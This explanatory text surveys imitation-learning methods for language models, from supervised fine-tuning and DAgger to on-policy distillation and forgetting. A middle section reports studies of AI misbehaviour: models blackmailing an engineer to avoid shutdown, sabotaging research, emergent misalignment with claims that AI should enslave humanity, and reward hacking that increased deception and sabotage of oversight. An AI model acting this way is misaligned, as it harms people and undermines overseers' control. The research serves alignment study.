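−Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, equate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the expert's action is the next token. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

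SFT requires the fewest resources of any form of imitation learning because it needs only prompts and demonstrations and never samples from the model. However, the model learns only to continue text that the demonstrator wrote, while in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

### How errors compound

Suppose a learner makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps in familiar situations, but its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it gets every later step wrong. It averages 4.9 mistakes in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. A learner that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2.

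*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in general, if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations an expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². The paper proposes an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce this gap.

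1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on all the data collected so far, and go back to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most about uεT, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When a single mistake ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

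For text, step 3 means supplying the right next token at every point in thousands of flawed replies, which a person could hardly do but another language model can do easily.

Plain cloning is also less fragile than the εT² rule suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the older analysis counts wrong actions, whereas SFT uses log-probabilities. These add up to the log-probability of the whole demonstration, so SFT fits complete replies. A longer demonstration also contains more examples, which can lower ε. They prove that the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to

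R · log M / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, M is the number of policies the learner could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T does not appear. If a reply receives one score between 0 and 1, its length makes no difference. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, as it does with DAgger.

The proof assumes that the same weights make the decision at every step, which is true of language models. It also assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Both assumptions are doubtful for text, because a small model cannot fully copy a large one and people answer the same question in many ways.

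When the expert's behaviour varies, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with the square of the length. But Foster and colleagues prove that no method of asking the expert for corrections avoids this in general, so variety alone is not a reason to prefer DAgger. Corrections help more when the expert's behaviour is complicated but mistakes are easy to fix. In one task they construct, cloning has to learn a complicated first move, while DAgger can get that move wrong and quickly learn the simple response that fixes it.

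In experiments by Foster and colleagues, longer tasks did not make behaviour cloning worse for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but they did for a small language model that had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the decline to the expert, which needed a more complex network to handle longer sequences.

### Inferring a reward without sampling

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations would be the best possible behaviour, and trains a policy to earn it. Early versions had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they revised the reward, which would be far too expensive for a language model. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced one such method, inverse soft Q-learning, to an extra term in the SFT loss. The loss for each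 token becomes

−log p(yᵢ) + λ·(Vᵢ + log p(yᵢ) − γVᵢ₊₁)²

Here Vᵢ is the estimated value of the text before token i, γ discounts later values, and λ sets the strength of the new term. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT.

The values come from the language model itself, which produces a raw score for every possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of those scores. Adding 5 to every score would raise V by 5 but leave the probabilities unchanged, so SFT leaves the level of V arbitrary, and the new term uses it.

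The expression in brackets is the model's implied reward for the token. If V falls from 2.0 to 1.5 across a token with probability 0.5, and γ is 1, the implied reward is 2.0 − 0.69 − 1.5 = −0.19, and the penalty is 0.036λ. The penalty includes the value of the text after the token, so it links each prediction to the ones that follow.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 models of up to three billion parameters and on a version of Google's PaLM 2. Accuracy on school mathematics and summaries improved slightly, and the outputs became noticeably more varied. On English-to-German translation, the setting with the best validation score raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The added variety is welcome because SFT caused the largest single loss of diversity in the Olmo 3 models. However, the team measured variety by how little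 the outputs overlapped and did not test whether readers would find the differences useful.

The method uses the same data as SFT and does not sample from the model. Each update took 4% longer than an SFT update on the smallest T5 model and 31% longer on the largest. Adding sampled replies would have more than doubled the method's time on the largest model. In a test on the smallest model, adding them increased variety but barely changed accuracy.

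Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that sampling helps so little because a language model cannot erase a token and return to the demonstrator's path. In a toy maze, learning from new attempts raised the success rate by more than 11% when the player could undo a wrong step, and by much less when it could not. This limit probably matters less for models trained to reason at length, which can write "that was wrong" and start again.

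### Covering every answer or choosing one

Imitation can also go wrong because the model cannot reproduce everything the demonstrators do. What it learns then depends on how we measure the difference between its behaviour and theirs. One such measure, KL divergence, can be computed in either direction.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a new job that pays well but has a long commute. Half the demonstrators answer "Yes, the pay is good" and half answer "No, the commute is too long". Imagine a model so limited that it has to choose its verdict and its reason independently.

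| Reply | Demonstrators | Model trained with forward KL | Model trained with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, the pay is good | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| No, the commute is too long | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Yes, the commute is too long | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| No, the pay is good | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Forward KL is the average of log(demonstrators' probability/model's probability) over the demonstrations. It heavily penalises a model that gives a demonstrated reply a low probability, so this model produces both verdicts and both reasons, and half its replies make no sense. Reverse KL is the average of log(model's probability/demonstrators' probability) over the model's own replies. It heavily penalises replies that the demonstrators would not give, so the model learns to give only one of the two sensible answers. It could equally well have learned to give "No, the commute is too long".

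The demonstrators' probabilities do not depend on the model's weights, so minimising forward KL is the same as minimising the SFT loss. A model with enough capacity could match the demonstrators exactly, which would make both forward and reverse KL zero. Real models do not match them exactly, and those trained by SFT tend to spread their probability too widely.

### Learning to recognise a demonstration

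To use reverse KL, a developer needs to know how likely the demonstrators were to write a reply that the model has just produced. Nobody knows this for human writers, but a classifier can estimate it. Train the classifier on equal numbers of demonstrations and model replies, and let D be the probability it gives that a reply is a demonstration. A perfect classifier would give

log D − log(1 − D) = log(demonstrators' probability/model's probability)

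The average of this quantity over the model's replies is minus the reverse KL, so the quantity can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues found GAIL hard to keep stable on text, partly because a language model decides when its reply ends. The model can learn to stop immediately if the rewards are negative, and it often wrote up to the length limit when they were positive. GAIL's updates also took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as SFT's, excluding sampling time.

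Sun and van der Schaar's approach, Alignment from Demonstrations, avoids the alternation by training the classifier once and using it to pick the best of N replies from the SFT model. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, while the models they trained were GPT-2 and the two-billion-parameter Gemma. A classifier could easily distinguish GPT-4 from such small models by its phrasing and format, without learning what makes a reply good. They therefore trained the classifier to distinguish a model's replies after SFT from its replies before SFT. An ideal classifier would score a reply by how much SFT had raised its probability, so picking the highest-scoring reply pushes the output further in the direction SFT had already moved it.

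With GPT-4 as judge, the selected replies beat ordinary SFT replies 68% to 18% on a harmlessness test and 93% to 3% on a helpfulness test, with the rest tied. They also beat replies selected by a reward model trained on preference judgements 42% to 23% on harmlessness, but lost to them 32% to 38% on helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that demonstrations can replace preference data. However, GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations and may favour replies that resemble its own.

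The approach needs demonstrations, samples from the model before and after SFT, and N samples for each answer at inference time. It also reintroduces a learned reward, which risks the over-optimisation that plain SFT avoids.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, make the language model its own classifier. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has finished SFT. In each round, the model from the previous round writes a reply y′ to every prompt in the SFT data. Training then reduces

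log(1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(y′))))

where y is the demonstration and s is β times the log of the reply's new probability divided by its probability in the previous round. This is the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the demonstration always taken as the better reply. In one example, a user asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration admits to having no current data and suggests buses, while the model's reply states unsupported percentages. SPIN makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely.

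SPIN used 50,000 existing demonstrations and no preference judgements. It raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, whereas further SFT on the original data either had no benefit or made the model worse. Chen and colleagues report results comparable to DPO with 62,000 extra preference pairs. Each round requires sampling one reply per prompt and training on two replies instead of one, so SPIN takes several times as much compute as a pass of SFT.

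SPIN cannot improve a model beyond the demonstrations, because once the model's replies match them, it has nothing left to learn from comparing the two. Because SPIN makes this comparison, which Sun and van der Schaar tried to avoid, the model may also learn the demonstrators' phrases, such as an apology for lacking current data, more easily than the judgement behind them.

### Grading every token

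If the demonstrator is another language model, the developer can compute its probabilities instead of estimating them. On-policy distillation uses the probabilities from this model, the teacher, to train another, the student.

1. The student writes a reply.
2. The teacher reads the reply, and a program records the probability that the teacher would have given to each token.
3. Each token receives the score log(teacher's probability/student's probability).
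4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

On-policy distillation scores each token the student generates by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. A token with a probability of 0.6 for the student and 0.1 for the teacher scores −1.79, and one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.69. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the idea to DAgger, since the teacher comments on situations the student reached by itself. The method needs prompts and access to the teacher's probabilities, but no written demonstrations.

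Scoring every token also addresses the poor credit assignment of reinforcement learning. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student model answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from the preceding text.

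Thinking Machines, an AI company, first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 400,000 demonstrations, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% by SFT alone would have taken two million demonstrations and 9 to 30 times as much computation, where the higher figure includes the computation a teacher would use to write the demonstrations. This estimate is less certain than the direct comparison by Qwen3's developers because it extrapolates from the earlier trend.

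| Training of a Qwen3 model | 2024 AIME | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

These figures leave out the training of the teacher. When Thinking Machines trained a teacher by reinforcement learning and then distilled it back into the original model, the student reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken. Distillation is thus an efficient way to copy a skill that another training process has already found.

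On-policy distillation can also restore behaviour that a model has lost in later training. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction score recovered to 83%, and the company score rose to 41%. A developer could use the same procedure to restore other behaviours if an earlier version of the model has them.

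### A model as its own teacher

A model often does better when it can see a worked example, so it can act as its own teacher when no stronger one is available. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the question and writes a reply. The teacher also sees a demonstration, and guides the student on each token of that reply. The student gradually learns to answer as if it had seen the demonstration.

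This can be read as inverse reinforcement learning. The implied reward for a reply is

log p(reply | question, demonstration) − log p(reply | question)

so a reply earns more if seeing the demonstration makes it more likely. The idea works only if the model understands what the demonstration is meant to teach. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with a demonstration. The demonstration contained the correct choice, so the 100% is not surprising by itself, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them.

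The teacher's replies also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model trained by SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26, so the student has less to change. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost much of them with SFT. Self-distillation needs the same demonstrations as SFT, but training is slower because the model has to write a reply to each prompt and then process it again as teacher. Song and Zheng note that the smallest model tested did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, and that training on medical questions still weakened some instruction following.

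The teacher's extra information can also be feedback on the student's own attempt. In a method called SDPO, the teacher receives an error message or a failed test from that attempt and then rescores the attempt. The prompt-evolution method GEPA also learns from error messages, but SDPO uses them to update the model's weights.

Self-distillation can also change a model's style. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly from a teacher that already did so, without a task reward or any loss of performance. Some GRPO runs that rewarded brevity alone had produced nonsense. Distilling from a brief, sensible teacher also penalises nonsense, because the teacher would rarely produce it.

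### When the teacher misleads

A student can lower its reverse KL in bad ways before it matches the teacher perfectly. Thinking Machines call the measure "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher would find the student's behaviour likely, which is true of a perfect match. Song and Zheng report that, without safeguards, students trained to reduce the reverse KL of whole replies quickly learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless text. This is partly because the total grows with length. If each token adds 0.1, a 10-token reply totals 1 and a 1,000-token reply totals 100, so the shorter reply scores much better. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive to write short replies.

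The teacher may also give poor advice about text it would never have written. In mathematics, it gets worse at correctly completing a student's solution as the student's part gets longer. DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes, but a language model that is good at solving problems from scratch may be much worse at recovering from a bad attempt.

A low score for a sampled token also does not show what the student should have written. The student receives credit for the right token only when it samples that token, which may almost never happen. Thinking Machines therefore began with SFT, which can introduce tokens that the student would not have sampled. Comparing the student's and teacher's full next-token probabilities gives the student more guidance but requires fuller access to the teacher.

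Choosing the highest-scoring teacher does not guarantee success either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the student and teacher need compatible thinking patterns, and that the teacher must have abilities the student did not encounter in its earlier training. A larger model from the same family may score higher but have few abilities that are new to the student.

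## What imitation does to a model's behaviour

Examples can cover only a few of the situations a model will be used in, so the result of steering with them depends on how the copied behaviour carries over to the rest. In LIMA (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it replied in the style of a good assistant. The same year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models on a stronger model's replies and found that the trained models copied its style but not its ability. Although these results seem opposed, both fit the view that a few examples mainly teach format and tone, while ability comes from pretraining.

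Imitation can also transfer ability if the examples show the reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems solved by a larger reasoning model. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 14.7% to 66.0% when the examples included the full reasoning, but only to 17.0% when they contained just the finished solution. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the full examples copied the length of the reasoning but gained little or nothing in ability, so Gudibande's warning still applies to small models.

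Directing a model's behaviour usually doesn't require teaching it a new ability. A capable model can already explain why blackmail is wrong, and the training examples have to make it act consistently with that explanation in situations they don't cover.

### Examples that give reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models and other companies' models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models not to do this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on different sets of examples, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

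| Examples added | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that discuss the ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The 15% is surprisingly high, because every example in that set showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like the ones in the tests. Training on them removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. To get better replies, the team gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new replies were more likely to explain why giving in would be wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored the temptation.

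In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, without using tools. These examples look much less like the tests, but they worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times the size. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, even though the examples were just as unlike the tests, so most of the benefit came from what the replies said.

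Another drawback of training directly on test-like dilemmas was that it lowered the misbehaviour score on the tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. A developer who trains this way can lose the ability to detect a problem without solving it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, although the two models also differ in other ways.

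Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all of Claude's safety training was chat, so in tests where the model acted on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Pretraining data includes many stories about dangerous AIs. Misbehaviour rose when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The team therefore trained a base model, before any chat training, on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail.

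Ordinary documents also taught the model the constitution's contents better than the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. The team does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

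These are one company's results on its own models, and the team tried many datasets against the same few tests, which favours datasets that happen to suit those tests. The models also seem not to have fully adopted the character described in the documents. After training on the constitution, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

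### Bad examples that spread

Imitation can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour far outside the tasks it was trained on. In *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before training. Some of those answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

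Control experiments narrow down the cause of this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the users' requests framed it as educational. Insecure code did produce the effect in models that had previously only been pretrained, so reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot be responsible. Training on number sequences with sinister associations also produced it, but training on ordinary numbers did not.

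The rate of misaligned answers varies widely across models and studies. One of the referees for *Nature* objected that, on a second set of questions fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied with later studies that found much higher rates. In one, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 40% to 51% of the time after training on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and Qwen3-32B did so 5% to 18% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for a model trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice, based on 1,344 answers from each model. These studies used different questions and judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but the effect clearly occurs in more than one model and with training data other than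 code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The written reasoning of some reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

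A simple calculation shows how the wording of a request could matter so much. Suppose a pretrained model can write as a careful programmer or a malicious one, with the malicious one starting at a weight of 1%. The malicious programmer puts hidden flaws in 90% of programs, and the careful one introduces them by mistake in 1%. By Bayes' rule, one insecure example raises the malicious programmer's weight to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both programmers would have supplied it, so the weight would have stayed at 1%.

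Fine-tuning favours changes that make the examples more probable, although it does not literally apply Bayes' rule. A shift towards a malicious character makes all 6,000 examples more probable at once. The same reasoning may explain why Claude learned more from replies that gave reasons. An assistant that ignores a chance to sabotage a rival may be principled or may have failed to notice the chance, but one that explains why sabotage would be wrong is much more likely to be principled.

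The *Nature* referee preferred a simpler explanation, that narrow training might just switch refusals off. Researchers had already found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. Betley and colleagues answered that their models volunteered harm in reply to innocent questions, which is quite different from how models trained to comply with harmful requests behave. The OpenAI experiments support their answer. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

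Switching to reinforcement learning does not remove the danger. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in narrow fields, it became broadly misaligned too. Their reward was deliberately perverse, however. Reward hacking on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not make the model malicious in general.

Good examples can dilute bad ones. In results that Betley and colleagues cite from Wang's team, misalignment appeared once bad examples made up about 75% of the training data for insecure code, but 25% was enough for medical advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Five showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth showed 18%. Repair also takes little data, since about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on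 insecure code. But a developer has to know that something is wrong before repairing it, and Wang's team found that subtle errors, which are harder to spot, did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

Bad examples may be riskier in some subjects than in others. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model every two training steps. Bad medical examples raised its score for malicious behaviour within the first 3–4% of training. Its tendency to make things up rose even earlier, which could serve as a warning. Bad mathematics examples hardly affected the score for malicious behaviour. In GPT-4o, however, incorrect mathematics caused about as much misalignment as incorrect advice on other subjects, so the Qwen result doesn't establish that mathematics is safe.

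### Memorising and generalising

The best-known criticism of SFT is that it does not generalise at all, although emergent misalignment shows that it can generalise very broadly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to reach 24 using the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table gives success rates for the game and accuracy per step for navigation, both under the changed rules.

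| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Versions of the tasks with images showed the same pattern. However, the gain from reinforcement learning on the card game was modest and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The gain was 6 points with ten rounds of checking and half a point with one. Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first, because the original model's replies rambled too much to score. But after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance under the changed rules.

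The collapse of SFT is the more striking result, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a mundane cause. The researchers trained models to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". A trained Qwen model never won when the prompt told it to use numbers instead. When they kept the new prompt but had the game accept the old words, the model won 93% of the time. It had learned to play but ignored the part of the prompt that listed the commands. That part had been identical in every training example, so ignoring it had never raised the loss.

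The remedy was to replace the commands with random words, different in each example and defined in the prompt. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Original commands | Numbers as commands | Larger board with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% |
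| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

The failure that made SFT look hopeless was easy to avoid. Varied commands taught the model to read the instructions, and worked reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. But the comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair than it looks. A model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same game wrote the worked reasoning, so SFT was copying something that reinforcement learning had found. Lin and colleagues also report no reinforcement learning run with varied commands, and their run on a Llama model reached only 43% even with the original commands. In the hardest version of the card game, which uses five cards, reinforcement learning did better than SFT on Llama, at 37% compared with 23%.

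Other researchers have changed the loss instead, for example by giving less weight to some tokens or limiting the size of each update. Lin and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the original during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This helped with renamed commands, but less than varying the prompts did. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the generalisation gap between SFT and RL in models that also take images as input.

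Some researchers may also have stopped training too early. When Ren and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on their mathematics examples once, it improved at mathematics but got worse at following instructions, as earlier critics of SFT had found. After eight passes, its accuracy at following instructions had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%, and its score on difficult science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%. Repeating a small set of examples also worked better than going through a larger set once. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 61.7% on the AIME after eight passes through 2,500 examples and 48.0% after one pass through 20,000.

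Training on poor examples made the model worse, and longer training did not fix this. Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions to the same problems with ones written by people, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. The model's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and its accuracy at following instructions fell to 52.8%.

Imitation sometimes generalises in unwanted ways. Training on full mathematical reasoning made all three of the models that Ren's team tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on just the final solutions to the same problems had a much smaller effect. After training on the full reasoning, 67% of the 14-billion-parameter model's replies contained excuses such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31% after training on the solutions and 6% before either kind of training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned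 to persist until it got past each obstacle, and that it came to treat its own reluctance as an obstacle too. Including reasoning in the examples is therefore not enough to make a model better behaved. Unlike the mathematics examples, which covered only how to do something, Claude's examples contained reasoning about whether to do it.

### Forgetting and the model's own replies

SFT also has a reputation for erasing a model's earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings each. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a good deal of theirs, with the largest losses after training on mathematics.

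Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) choose differently among them. For example, a model might answer a question with correct reply A 60% of the time, correct reply B 10% of the time, and wrong replies otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards correctness can remove the wrong replies and keep A and B in the same proportion, at 86% and 14%, which gives a KL divergence from the starting model of −log 0.7, or 0.36. If the demonstrations always give B, SFT moves the model to B alone, at a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.3. Both resulting models are always right, but SFT has changed the model far more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, even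 without a KL penalty.

KL divergence on the new task also predicted forgetting on other tasks. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, whichever method had trained the network, and for 71% in the language models. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own replies and learns from wrong replies as well as right ones. Either difference might explain the result, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested them separately. A method that reinforced only the model's own correct replies forgot as little as GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong replies forgot about as much as SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own replies. SFT could also match reinforcement learning if its examples came from a model that reinforcement learning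 had already trained. In the digits experiment, SFT did better than reinforcement learning when the researchers trained the network on the correct labels they had calculated to be closest to its starting behaviour.

Other results show a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds less forgetting with GRPO than with SFT, and less with SFT when it uses replies produced by reinforcement learning. But across its models and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Evolution strategies are a clearer exception because, with 30 copies, they changed a model's replies on the trained task less than GRPO did but damaged its other abilities more.

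Training a model on replies close to its own also preserves its faults. When Claude wrote well-behaved replies to the test-like dilemmas without extra instructions, training on them barely changed how it acted. Claude also wrote the replies that worked, but with guidance that the developers later removed. Self-distillation is similar, but uses a demonstration instead of guidance. The most promising examples for correcting behaviour seem to be those that differ from the model's own replies in little besides the behaviour that needs to change.

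## How far the alternatives differ from reinforcement learning

In Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's experiments on forgetting, a model trained only on its own correct replies kept its older abilities as well as one trained with GRPO did. The two methods behaved alike because, on average, they push the weights in the same direction. Reward conditioning and on-policy distillation are also meant to produce policies that reinforcement learning would reach with a suitable reward. Evolution strategies (ES) usually maximise the same reward as reinforcement learning.

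### Imitating replies that pass a test

Reinforcement learning algorithms for language models estimate the policy gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the expected reward fastest. For one prompt, it is the average of

r(y) · ∇log p(y)

over the model's own replies, where ∇log p(y) is the direction that makes reply y more likely. If a reply earns 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, the failures drop out. What remains is the average of ∇log p(y) over the passing replies, multiplied by the pass rate q. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the passing replies follows the same average without the factor q, as a comparison with the gradients in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) confirms.

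Discarding the failures loses nothing on average because the probabilities of all replies add up to one, so ∇log p(y) averages to zero over everything the model writes. Korbak notes in an online comment that a model retrained on all its own output, unfiltered, should therefore not change on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which likewise reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

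The factor q, a prompt's pass rate, matters when there are many prompts. If a developer samples eight replies to each prompt and trains on every one that passes, easy prompts supply more examples, and the training reproduces the policy gradient. Training on only one passing reply per prompt instead raises the average of log q. Compared with the policy gradient, this gives a passing reply nine times as much weight on a prompt with a 10% pass rate as on one with a 90% pass rate.

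*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that log q is the natural objective and that ordinary reinforcement learning only approximates it. The logarithm expands as

log q = −(1 − q) − (1 − q)²/2 − (1 − q)³/3 − …

If q is the probability that one attempt succeeds, then (1 − q)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, and pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds. Raising log q improves pass@k for every k, because log q can be written as a sum in which each pass@k has weight 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the first term, pass@1. In the paper's experiments, models trained on log q needed up to 20 times less sampling at test time than models trained with GRPO.

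The match with the policy gradient holds only while the replies come from the current model. When they come from elsewhere, discarding failures also helps because a model trained on failures can keep lowering their probability without limit, which can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training on passing replies alone is stable because its objective has an upper bound.

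### When the test rewards deception

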